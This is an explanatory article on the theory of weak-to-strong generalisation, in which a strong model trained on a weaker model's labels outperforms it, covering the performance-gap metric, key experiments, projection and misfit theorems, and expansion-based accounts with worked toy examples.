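# Why weak-to-strong generalisation works: the theoretical accounts and when they predict failure

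## What is weak-to-strong generalisation, and why does it need explaining?

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable machine learning model learns a task only from the flawed labels of a less capable model, and ends up better at the task than the model that supplied the labels. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023, in experiments where a small language model stood in for human supervisors and a large one stood in for a future system more capable than those supervisors. Researchers have since developed a sizeable body of theory to explain the effect, mostly because the obvious prediction is that it shouldn't happen.

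The procedure has three steps:

1. A *weak teacher* learns the task from n examples with true labels, meaning labels from a trusted source such as a dataset's answer key. (True labels can still contain some noise.)
2. The teacher labels N fresh inputs. Researchers call its answers *pseudo-labels*, and nobody uses the true labels of these inputs.
3. A *strong student* learns from the N pseudo-labels and nothing else.

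The teacher and student both start as pre-trained models, which have already been trained on a large amount of general text. The training in steps 1 and 3 is fine-tuning, a comparatively brief adjustment to one task.

### Measuring the effect

For comparison, experimenters also train the strong model on true labels. That model is the *strong ceiling*, the reference for the best the student could have done. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the paper that introduced the effect, defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, as

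PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

PGR is unstable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. If the teacher scores 79% and the ceiling is 80%, a chance increase of one percentage point in the student's score can move PGR from 0 to 1.

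Results in this field use three different standards of success, and it's easy to mistake success on one for success on another. The least demanding is that the student beats its teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) uses this standard to define whether the effect occurs at all, and uses PGR separately to measure how good it is. The most demanding standard is that the student reaches the ceiling.

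The *strong baseline*, which is the strong model trained directly on the n true labels that the teacher had, lies between them. Practitioners should care about how the student compares with this baseline. In the example, the student has a PGR of 0.75, but if the strong baseline scores 78%, using the weak teacher was a waste of time because training the strong model directly on the n labels would have worked better. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks this comparison with a separate "outperforming ratio" alongside PGR.

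Burns and colleagues split each of their language datasets in half, with one half for the teacher and the other for the student. A strong model trained on the true labels in the teacher's half would presumably have performed close to the ceiling, so their students probably would not have beaten it. The theory papers usually assume that pseudo-labels far outnumber true labels, which gives the student a real chance of beating such a model.

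### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models that share GPT-4's general architecture and pre-training data but differ in size. The largest took about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task.

The first was a set of 22 standard language datasets, on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, converted to yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers, and often more than 50% when the student was one of the largest models. PGR rose with both teacher size and student size.

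Results on chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best next move, were more mixed. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000. PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but fell to nearly zero with the smallest teachers. PGR also fell as the student got bigger.

The last task, reward modelling, was the closest to how companies train assistants. Students had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred, using the data behind ChatGPT. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

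These figures are for naive training, where the student is trained only to fit the pseudo-labels. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differ from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their modifications helped in every setting.

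The basic effect has been replicated outside OpenAI. EleutherAI, a research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small open model, to teach Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. Every model was nearly perfect on four of them, so the effect could not be measured there. PGR was positive on the other 21. EleutherAI's default recipe included the confidence term, but in their tests it made little difference at this scale.

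More recent numbers look spectacular at first. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, propose a method for filtering out unreliable pseudo-labels, but they also report what happens without the filter, and they report how the student scored before any training. PGR follows from their figures:

| Task, teacher → student | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training | Ceiling | PGR | Share of the training benefit recovered |
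|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B → 8B | 52.6 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Competition maths, Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

(All scores are percentages correct. The last column starts from the untrained student instead of the teacher.)

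In the second row, the PGR is 0.83, but the student was already 30 points ahead of its teacher before it saw any pseudo-labels, and training added only 0.9 of a point. A high PGR on a modern model can therefore mostly reflect what the model could already do. In the knowledge and maths rows, the teacher is also a pre-trained model used as is, without step 1. The chess row shows the effect of training more clearly, because the untrained student scored zero under the test format used. After training, it recovered 38% of the gap.

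Human preferences remain the hard case for weak-to-strong generalisation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Qwen1.5-0.5B teach Qwen3-4B to judge chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97.

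Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method carried over to maths with a PGR of 0.94 and to coding with 0.47. But when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. Several of the winning methods also use the student's untrained predictions or internal activations as a second source of evidence. This is a good way to get a better model, but it departs from the basic procedure that most of the theory tries to explain.

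The effect isn't automatic either. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students from hundreds of snapshots of two models saved during pre-training. Students from the earliest snapshots did not beat their teachers.

### Why this is strange

The teacher in the earlier example gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, and the student's training objective rewards only agreement with the teacher. To reach 75%, the student has to disagree with the teacher on at least 15 of every 100 questions, mostly where the teacher is wrong. For example, it could reverse 20 of the teacher's 40 wrong answers and only 5 of the 60 right ones. But the training data doesn't show which answers are wrong, and each reversal on a training question worsens the student's score on its objective.

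Burns and colleagues argue that, with infinite data, naive fitting should produce perfect imitation of the teacher and a PGR of zero. Some evidence supports this. They saw students start to pick up the teacher's errors during training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated weak-to-strong generalisation, even with a big gap in capacity. EleutherAI observes that the effect depends on the student not being too good at what it is trained to do.

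Weak-to-strong generalisation needs explaining because the teacher's errors are systematic. A trained teacher is a fixed function, so it makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same question, and its mistakes follow patterns in the inputs that a student can learn. If the errors were random, a student with enough examples would average them out.

Another reply, that the student can't copy the teacher's errors because it represents the world differently, may well be true of some pairs of models but can't explain every case. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, construct a setting where the student can represent the teacher perfectly and the teacher's accuracy falls towards chance as the problem grows. They prove that the student's error can still go to zero. In some versions of this setting, even a strong model trained on the true labels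 fails, so the student outperforms it.

Or perhaps the student already knew the answers, as the table suggests. This is surely part of the explanation for modern models, but it doesn't explain how that knowledge can survive training on thousands of wrong labels. Sometimes it doesn't survive. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without that training.

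### The simplified models behind the theory

Nobody can prove much about a full language model, so nearly all the theorems concern a linear predictor on fixed features. *Features* are the numbers a pre-trained model uses to represent an input. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and training changes only these weights.

In a toy case small enough to check by hand, the task is to score customer reviews. A pre-trained model represents each review by two features. The first tracks tone and is either 3 or −3. The second tracks something irrelevant, such as length, and is either 1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common. The true score equals the first feature, so the right weights on the two features are (1, 0).

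**The kernel regime.** Fine-tuning a real network changes millions of internal weights, which looks nothing like adjusting two numbers. The bridge is an approximation. If fine-tuning moves the network's weights θ only slightly from their pre-trained values θ₀, then the output is nearly linear in the movement:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x) · (θ − θ₀).

Here φ(x) lists how much a small change to each weight would change the output for input x. These sensitivities act as the features, and they stay fixed as long as the weights move only a little. Dong's *Understanding Post-training through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* contrasts this "lazy" regime with training from scratch, where the weights move by an amount comparable to their own size and the features change.

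The assumption that features stay fixed during fine-tuning holds by construction in some experiments, such as those where Yao and colleagues froze the network and trained only a linear layer on top. In others it's doubtful. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier with true labels on a strong model's last-layer activations and got 72% accuracy on average. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier, they got 78%, so fine-tuning had improved the representation. This is evidence against fixed features, but it doesn't refute the assumption, because the sensitivities φ(x) are a much richer set than last-layer activations. It is still a reason to be a little cautious about applying the theorems.

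Most of the theory measures a predictor by its squared error, the average of (prediction − truth)². Suppose the teacher in the toy case learns from n = 2 true labels, for reviews with features (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both reviews deserve a score of 3, but the raters mistakenly wrote 3.5 and 2.5. The only pair of weights that fits both labels is (1, 0.5). With these weights, the teacher is off by half a point on every possible review, so its squared error is 0.25.

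Lower squared error does not always mean higher accuracy. If the task were only to say whether a review is positive or negative, this teacher would already be right every time, so a student with half its squared error would be no more accurate.

If the raters' errors are random, with each label equally likely to be half a point too high or too low, the teacher ends up with weights (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (1.17, 0) or (0.83, 0). These average to (1, 0), which is correct, so the teacher's error comes entirely from noise in its training sample. Statisticians call this part of the error *variance*. *Bias* is the part that would remain after averaging over all such samples, either because the model can't express the truth or because something in its training keeps it from learning the truth. If a model had only the length feature, its error would be all bias. The best it could do is predict 0 for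 everything, which gives a squared error of 9.

A student with the same two features fits the pseudo-labels that the teacher, with weights (1, 0.5), gives to new reviews. If the student uses least squares, any two different reviews that aren't mirror images of each other are enough to set its weights to (1, 0.5), and a larger N doesn't change them. The raters' slips were random, but they are now fixed in one of the teacher's weights, so every pseudo-label repeats the same mistake. Because the student copies the teacher exactly, its gain (the teacher's error minus its own) and its PGR are both zero. An explanation of weak-to-strong generalisation has to change at least one of these assumptions.

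Features differ in how much they vary. The first feature has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. The **covariance spectrum** is the list of these variances from largest to smallest, here (9, 1). When features are correlated, we first rotate to uncorrelated directions, called the principal directions, and list the variances along those. Real models have many directions, and the variances typically fall off fast. The spectrum matters because common training methods treat large-variance and small-variance directions very differently.

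**The ridge penalty.** A ridge penalty adds a charge for large weights. The student minimises

average of (its prediction − pseudo-label)² + λ × (sum of its squared weights),

where λ sets the price. With plenty of pseudo-labels, the penalty multiplies the teacher's weight in each direction by variance / (variance + λ). At λ = 1 that means 9/10 for the first feature and 1/2 for the second. The student of the (1, 0.5) teacher gets weights (0.9, 0.25) and a squared error of about 0.15, against the teacher's 0.25. With a ceiling that has no error at all, PGR is 0.39. The student has beaten its teacher by failing to imitate it, and the failure helped because the teacher's mistake lay in the direction that the penalty shrinks most.

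That teacher was a favourable case. If the teacher had come out at (0.83, 0), its first weight would already be too small, and the penalty would increase the error. Across the four equally likely teachers, the student's error averages 0.22, with 0.09 from bias introduced by the penalty and 0.13 from the remaining variance. This is still slightly better than the teacher's average. At λ = 3, the student's average error is 0.64, which is much worse than the teacher's.

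**Minimum-norm interpolation.** This method applies when there is no penalty and there are too few labels to determine the weights. If the student's only pseudo-label is the teacher's score of 3.5 for the review (3, 1), infinitely many pairs of weights fit it exactly. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, here (1.05, 0.35). The ridge regression solution approaches this pair as λ shrinks to zero, which is why the literature calls this case "ridgeless". Ordinary gradient descent on squared error also reaches this pair when it starts from zero weights.

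This student fits its one pseudo-label exactly and has a squared error of about 0.15, again better than the teacher's 0.25. If the label had been for (3, −1), which the teacher scored 2.5, the weights would have been (0.75, −0.25) and the error about 0.63. With one label, whether the student beats the teacher depends on which example is drawn. A second, different label would make the student a copy of the teacher again. But Wu and Sahai study models with far more features than training examples, where the student can fit thousands of pseudo-labels exactly even though the data leave most of its weights undetermined.

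## Which of the teacher's errors is the student unable to copy?

In the review-scoring example, the student copied its teacher's mistaken weight on length because it had a length feature too. Suppose instead that pre-training left the student with only the tone feature. It fits the same pseudo-labels, each equal to tone plus half of length, using a single weight on tone. Length is unrelated to tone, so with plenty of pseudo-labels the best weight is 1. The student then scores every review correctly, although the teacher is still off by half a point on each one.

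The teacher's error depended on length, so the student couldn't reproduce it with any weight on tone. No step in the procedure had to detect a mistake. The geometric account of weak-to-strong generalisation extends this idea to real models. It holds that the student drops whatever part of the teacher's error it can't represent and copies the rest.

### Training as projection

Think of each predictor as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions:

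D(a, b) = average over inputs x of (a(x) − b(x))².

Let y be the truth, g the teacher and s the trained student. The teacher's error is the distance D(g, y), and the student's error is D(s, y). The distance D(s, g) is the *misfit*, the student's disagreement with the teacher that remains after training.

All the predictors a student could learn form a set, its *class*. For a linear predictor on fixed features this set is flat, like a line or a plane. A student that minimises squared error on unlimited pseudo-labels ends up at the point of the set closest to g, which geometers call the projection of g. If the truth lies in the flat set too, then the truth, the student and the teacher form a triangle with a right angle at the student, and Pythagoras gives

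D(g, y) = D(s, y) + D(s, g).

The student's gain is therefore exactly its misfit. In the tone-only example, 0.25 = 0 + 0.25.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the set doesn't have to be flat. It only has to be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two predictors in the class is also in the class. Their main theorem is

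student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The proof is short. Start at the student s and move a small fraction t of the way towards the truth. By convexity, the new point s + t(y − s) is still in the class. But s was the closest point to the teacher, so the move can't reduce the distance to g. Expanding the square gives

2t × average of (y − s)(s − g) + t² × D(s, y) ≥ 0.

Divide by t and let t shrink to zero, and it follows that the average of (y − s)(s − g) is not negative. Now write the teacher's error as the average of ((y − s) + (s − g))², which expands to

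D(g, y) = D(s, y) + D(s, g) + 2 × average of (y − s)(s − g).

The last term is at least zero, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

The theorem assumes squared error, a convex class that contains the true function, and enough pseudo-labels to find the exact best fit. The teacher can be any function. The strongest assumption is that the class contains the true function, since it means the strong ceiling has no error.

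Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version. If the ceiling has error ε and the student trains on N pseudo-labels, the inequality still holds up to extra terms of order √ε and N^(−1/4), provided all predictions stay within fixed bounds. These terms can be large. An ε of 0.01 gives √ε = 0.1, and halving the N^(−1/4) term takes 16 times as many pseudo-labels.

### Misfit and gain in experiments

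Charikar and colleagues ran their cleanest test on synthetic data. They used a random five-layer network as the true representation of the inputs, then pre-trained a two-layer teacher and an eight-layer student on ten tasks built from it. For each of 100 new tasks, they trained only a final linear layer on each model. Gain and misfit were nearly equal across these tasks. They saw the same pattern after adding a nonlinear function on top of the linear layer, which makes the class non-convex, so the theorem no longer covers it.

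Charikar and colleagues then tested predictions of molecular properties, such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pre-trained on molecules, and the teachers were two-layer models with much less pre-training. The plots again show gain rising with misfit, but the tabulated numbers don't fit the simple inequality, under which the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. On the Lipop dataset, this limit was 0.90 for the largest teacher, but the student's error was 1.07. Across three datasets and eight teachers, the student's average error was above the limit in all 24 cases. On the ESOL dataset, the student's predictions differed from one teacher's by so much more than that teacher's differed from the true values that the limit fell to −0.89, which no squared error can satisfy. The student's error there was 1.39. Charikar and colleagues attribute these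 results to the extra terms in the looser theorem, which is reasonable, but it means that the misfit was not a safe estimate of the gain on real data.

Misfit was still somewhat useful for ranking students. On Lipop and ESOL, the student with the lowest limit also had the lowest error. On FreeSolv, the third dataset, the student with the lowest limit had an error of 5.00, while another student had an error of 3.84.

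Another of their experiments reverses the roles, so that the eight-layer network teaches the two-layer one. The student is then worse than its teacher by roughly the misfit, instead of better. A good teacher's labels are nearly correct, so what the student fails to copy is mostly correct too. The larger network isn't always the stronger model, however. When they cut pre-training from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250, the eight-layer network learned a poorer representation than the two-layer one and lost accuracy as a student.

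### When part of the truth is also out of reach

An exact formula covers the case where the student can't represent the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider a student that projects its teacher onto a *span*, the flat set of all weighted sums of its features. They split the teacher's error into a part inside the span and a part outside it, and do the same for the truth. Measuring each part by its average square,

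student's error = teacher's error inside + truth outside,

gain = teacher's error outside − truth outside.

The student can't copy the teacher's errors that lie outside the span of its own features. This helps, but the student also loses any part of the truth that lies outside that span. That missing part is also the error of the strong ceiling, because training on true labels can't help a model express something its features leave out.

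Suppose the teacher's error has size 1 inside the span and size 2 outside it. The squares are 1 and 4, so the teacher's error is 5. If the student can represent the truth, it keeps only the inside part and has an error of 1. But if the truth has a squared part of 6 outside the span, in a direction separate from the teacher's mistakes, the student's error is 1 + 6 = 7 and it does worse than its teacher. The table shows these two cases, followed by two that use the numbers from an example by Li and Cai:

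| Teacher's error inside | Teacher's error outside | Ceiling's error | Teacher's total error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 10 | −2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | −1 |

(The misfit column assumes that the missing part of the truth and the teacher's outside error lie in separate directions. The other columns don't depend on this.)

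The failure with a ceiling error of 6 isn't very surprising, because that "strong" model would do worse than its teacher even if it were trained on true labels. The bottom row is more worrying, because the student does worse than its teacher even though its ceiling error is 2, well below the teacher's 5. The only difference from the row above is that the student can now copy most of the teacher's error. The same student can therefore do much better with one teacher than with another that is equally accurate.

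The table also shows that misfit alone doesn't prove a gain, since the largest misfit, 10, goes with the largest loss. When the directions are separate, as assumed here, the misfit overstates the gain by exactly twice the ceiling's error. This may partly explain why the misfit was always larger than the gain with the molecules. Li and Cai prove that, in general, unlabelled data alone can't be used to tell a gain from a loss.

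Their formula applies only to squared error and unlimited pseudo-labels, and all their tests use synthetic data. It is also exact only for projections. A ridge penalty shrinks the student's predictions, which adds another term. They illustrate this with a student that halves its teacher's predictions. If the truth is 1 and the teacher correctly predicts 1, the student predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25, even though it can represent the truth. If the teacher wrongly predicts 2, the student correctly predicts 1. Shrinkage can therefore help a student beat its teacher, as it did for the ridge student in the toy case, but the projection argument doesn't explain that improvement.

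### Beyond squared error and convex classes

Language models mostly train on classification, where the usual objective is cross-entropy, a penalty based on the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case. They use *Bregman divergences*, a family of measures of difference that each come from a convex function ψ:

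D(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − (slope of ψ at b) × (a − b).

A Bregman divergence is the gap at a between the curve ψ and its tangent at b. With ψ(a) = a², it is the squared difference, (a − b)². Another choice of ψ gives the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It differs from cross-entropy by an amount that depends only on the true labels. Every Bregman divergence satisfies a version of the Pythagorean inequality for convex sets, so the earlier argument applies to them too.

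KL divergence isn't symmetric. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9, the divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. The theorem requires the student to minimise KL(student, teacher), while standard training minimises KL(teacher, student). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for KL(student, teacher) when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The standard direction has weaker theoretical support, although *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports synthetic experiments in which gain roughly equalled misfit in both directions.

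The inequality also requires the student's class of models to be convex, and the class of simple yes-or-no classifiers isn't. Such a classifier uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. The average of two S-curves with different midpoints can have two steps, which no single S-curve has. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by letting the student be a weighted average of k classifiers on the same features. The inequality then holds with an extra term of order 1/√k. They used k = 100 in most experiments.

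Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this recipe with GPT-2 teaching three larger versions of itself on four text datasets, and with AlexNet, an early image classifier, teaching two stronger image models. All the models kept their features fixed. Larger GPT-2 students had both a larger misfit and a lower test loss, as the theory suggests. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, as it was with the molecules. Students trained on true labels still had a substantial loss, so the truth was outside their class. When they evaluated against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels, gain and misfit matched much better. This supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't test the assumption that the student can represent the truth, because it replaces the truth with something the student can represent.

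Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, do without both convexity and the assumption that the student can represent the truth. They average over many possible training runs, and prove that

average student error ≤ average teacher error − average misfit + residual.

The residual depends on the *posterior mean teacher*, which is the average prediction one would get by retraining the teacher many times and keeping only the runs that lead to one particular student. The residual is zero when the student's predictions match this average.

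The four equally likely teachers of the toy case show how that can happen. A tone-only student taught by either (1, 0.5) or (1, −0.5) ends up at (1, 0), the average of those two teachers. The other two teachers give length no weight, so the student copies each exactly and again matches the average of the teachers that produce it. The teacher's error averages 0.25, and the student's error and the misfit each average 0.125. The right angle from the Pythagorean argument is still there, but it comes from averaging over teachers instead of from the shape of the student's class.

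Without the assumptions, the inequality implies a gain only when the residual is smaller than the misfit. Xu and colleagues show that this happens in one solvable case, with a linear teacher with d weights, a very wide student, and N < d pseudo-labels. The residual vanishes and the misfit approaches B(1 − N/d), where B is the variance of each teacher weight across training runs.

The example offers limited reassurance because its assumptions keep the total size of the average teacher's weights bounded while the noise in them grows with d. For large d, the teacher's output is therefore almost pure noise, and a student that predicted zero for everything would do even better. The wide student could also have represented its teacher exactly. It improved on the teacher because there were too few pseudo-labels to determine all the teacher's weights, not because it couldn't represent the teacher's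 errors.

Their experiments fine-tuned entire GPT-2 and Qwen models, so they come closer to normal practice. Students that learned from the averaged predictions of several teachers had lower test loss than students of single teachers. The difference narrowed as the students got larger, as we'd expect if larger students come closer to the average teacher even when they learn from only one. Reversing the cross-entropy helped less consistently. The reversed objective gave higher accuracy than the standard one in all six teacher–student pairs on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, but in only one of six on a dataset about harmlessness.

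### Tracing the errors back to the teacher's features

These theorems all take the teacher's error as given, while *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) studies where it comes from. The paper analyses a teacher and a student that each train a linear predictor with a ridge penalty on fixed features. It divides each model's features into two parts. The *principal* part consists of directions that behave the same way in the training sample as on new inputs. The remainder consists of directions that look like noise and have little in common from one example to the next. A model can use the remainder to memorise training labels, but what it memorises this way has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

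Let **y** be the list of true labels for the N inputs that the teacher labels. The matrix P_teacher takes such a list and keeps the part that the teacher can express with its principal features, slightly shrunk by regularisation. P_student does the same for the student, and I is the matrix that changes nothing. The theorem states that, with high probability and for large samples,

average squared gap between student and ceiling ≈ ‖P_student (I − P_teacher) **y**‖² / N,

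where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the entries. On the right-hand side, (I − P_teacher)**y** is what the teacher misses, which makes up its error. Multiplying by P_student keeps only what the student can express. An error therefore passes to the student only if the teacher's principal features miss something that the student's principal features can represent. This holds even if the student fits the pseudo-labels almost perfectly in training.

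The formula gives the student's distance from its ceiling, which nearly equals the student's error when the ceiling is nearly perfect. With little regularisation and well-behaved features, the student's error is roughly this distance plus the ceiling's error.

Xue and colleagues work through an example where the answer y is a random number with variance 1. The student has a principal feature equal to y, while the teacher's principal feature is a mixture, √0.6 y + √0.4 z, where z is unrelated noise. The teacher's best prediction from this feature is 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error has two parts:

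- It adds 0.49z, which contributes 0.24 to the squared error. The student has no principal feature that tracks z, so it drops this part.
- It predicts 0.6y where it should predict y. The shortfall of 0.4y contributes 0.16, and the student copies it in full.

The teacher's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16. With a perfect ceiling, that is a PGR of 0.6. The student's feature contains the exact answer, but its predictions are too close to zero because its teacher's were, and more pseudo-labels won't change that. (If the task were only to say whether y is positive, this student would always be right.)

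Although a student can benefit from lacking its teacher's bad features, it can't make up for good features the teacher lacks. The length-only model from the review example is a worse teacher. A student with the tone feature could learn the task perfectly, but the teacher's pseudo-labels are all 0, so the student inherits the full error of 9. *What Makes a Strong Model?* reaches the same conclusion in another linear model, where features missing from the teacher limit the student and make it discard information it could have learned.

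This theorem is more informative than the misfit inequality because it identifies which of the teacher's errors remain in the student, and Xue and colleagues use it to derive a score that doesn't need true labels. But it assumes that training samples are large enough for both models to estimate their principal directions reliably, so the teacher's errors come from what its features miss. The theorem doesn't cover the original two-label teacher, whose error was entirely variance.

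### Students that can copy everything

According to the projection formula, once a student's span contains the truth, adding features without removing any should shrink the gain or leave it unchanged. Any growth in the span can then only let in more of the teacher's error. In the chess results of Burns and colleagues, PGR did fall as students got bigger, but on their language tasks it rose.

The account is consistent with the language results if a larger model's features differ from a smaller model's, rather than being the same features with more added. The GPT-2 experiments of Mulgund and Pabbaraju are some evidence for this, because misfit increased with student size even though larger models have more features to fit with. The evidence isn't conclusive, because their training objective is non-convex and penalises large weights, so some of the misfit may come from incomplete fitting rather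 than an inability to represent the teacher.

Full fine-tuning is harder for the projection argument to explain. Burns and colleagues let training change all of the student's weights, and large networks with that freedom can fit almost any set of labels. If the student's class contains the teacher, the projection of the teacher is the teacher itself, so misfit and gain are both zero, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out. Yet Wu and Sahai's students succeed in this situation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that even a student with the same class and training rule as its teacher can improve on it if the number of pseudo-labels is in an intermediate range. The projection argument misses such cases because it assumes unlimited pseudo-labels and a perfect fit to them, and under those conditions these students would copy their teachers exactly.

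## How can a student correct wrong labels by treating similar inputs alike?

A student that can copy its teacher exactly may not if it tends to give similar inputs the same answer. Suppose a teacher labels four paraphrases of a favourable review positive and a fifth negative. A student that can't easily tell the five apart will call them all positive, because that contradicts one label instead of four. It corrects the fifth label without being told which label was wrong.

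*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns this idea into a theory of classification. The theory covers both *pseudo-label correction*, in which the student correctly classifies inputs that the teacher mislabelled, and *coverage expansion*, in which it correctly classifies inputs that the teacher left unlabelled. Unlabelled inputs are common in practice because rule-based teachers have no rule for many inputs, and practitioners often discard a teacher's low-confidence labels.

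Unlike the misfit theorems, this theory doesn't need a convex class of students. It makes assumptions about which inputs resemble each other instead.

### Scattered and clustered errors

Take 25 reviews that are all truly positive, in five groups of five paraphrases. The student gives one answer per group, and picks the answer that agrees with the most pseudo-labels. How well it does depends on where the teacher's errors fall:

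| Teacher's errors | Teacher's error rate | Student's disagreement with the teacher | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each group | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| All five in one group | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Three in one group, none elsewhere | 12% | 8% | 20% |

When the errors are scattered, each group has four right labels and one wrong one, so the student learns the majority label and corrects the error. When the errors fill a group, it has no right labels, and the student copies every error. In the bottom row, wrong labels outnumber right ones three to two, so the student gets all five inputs wrong and ends up less accurate than its teacher.

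With two possible answers, a simple identity covers all three rows. Every correction is a disagreement that removes an error, and every other disagreement adds one. So

student's error = teacher's error + disagreement − 2 × corrections,

where each term is a share of all inputs. In the top row this is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. To prove that a student beats its teacher, we therefore need a guarantee that enough of its disagreements are corrections.

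### Expansion and robustness

Lang and colleagues get this guarantee from two properties. Both depend on a *neighbourhood*, a rule that determines which inputs count as similar. A text's neighbours could be its fluent paraphrases, or all texts whose features lie within some distance of its own.

A student is **robust** at an input if it gives that input and all its neighbours the same answer.

**Expansion** is a property of the data and the teacher's errors. Consider the inputs of one true class, and call them good if the teacher labelled them correctly and bad if it didn't. Expansion holds with factor c if, for every relevant set U that contains more than a share q of the good inputs,

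share of bad inputs with a neighbour in U ≥ c × share of good inputs in U.

The relevant sets are those on which some possible student is both right and robust. In the example, these are the good reviews from any combination of whole groups. If each group has one error, two groups contain 40% of the good reviews, and the neighbours of those reviews include 40% of the bad ones. The shares match for any number of groups, so c = 1. If all the errors are in one group, no bad review has a good neighbour, so c = 0.

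Now let α be the teacher's error rate on this class, d the student's disagreement with the teacher, and ρ the share of inputs at which the student isn't robust. The theorem on pseudo-label correction states that

student's error ≤ α + d − 1.5cα + [2α / (1 − 2α)] × ρ.

If the student is robust everywhere, the last term is zero. Comparing the remaining terms with the identity above then shows that the theorem guarantees the student corrects at least a fraction 0.75c of the wrong labels. This is because a student that fits its labels fairly well is right on most of the good inputs, and expansion means that these inputs have many bad neighbours. A robust student gives those neighbours the same answer, which is the right one.

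The theorem requires α to be below one half and q to be below 0.75(1 − 2α). It also requires that the student disagree with the teacher, or fail to be robust, on at most a share (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of inputs. In the top row of the example, this limit is 35%, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 20%. The bound on the student's error is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 10%, while its actual error is zero. A tighter version of the theorem gives a bound of zero. In the middle row, where c = 0, the bound is 20%, the same as the teacher's error.

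Perfect robustness is a strong assumption, since most classifiers change their answer for at least some small changes to an input. Lang and colleagues therefore also prove the result for students that, for most inputs, give the same answer to the input and most of its neighbours. For example, if a student gives an input and a random neighbour different answers 1% of the time on average, then at most 10% of inputs can have more than a tenth of their neighbours answered differently. This version of the result requires the data to satisfy a stricter kind of expansion that doesn't depend on a few rare links between neighbours.

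Neither version explains why training would produce a robust student. The theory assumes the robustness and works out what follows from it.

### Inputs that the teacher left unlabelled

Suppose each group of paraphrases also contains five reviews with no label. A robust student gives them the same answer as the rest of the group, so if it gets the labelled reviews right, it gets these right too.

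The theorem on coverage expansion makes this precise. It assumes that the student's mistakes on unlabelled inputs expand to the good labelled inputs, and that its right answers expand to the bad ones, both with factor c. For a student that is robust on the unlabelled inputs, with α and d still measured on the labelled ones,

student's error on unlabelled inputs ≤ the larger of q and (d − cα) / [c(1 − 2α)].

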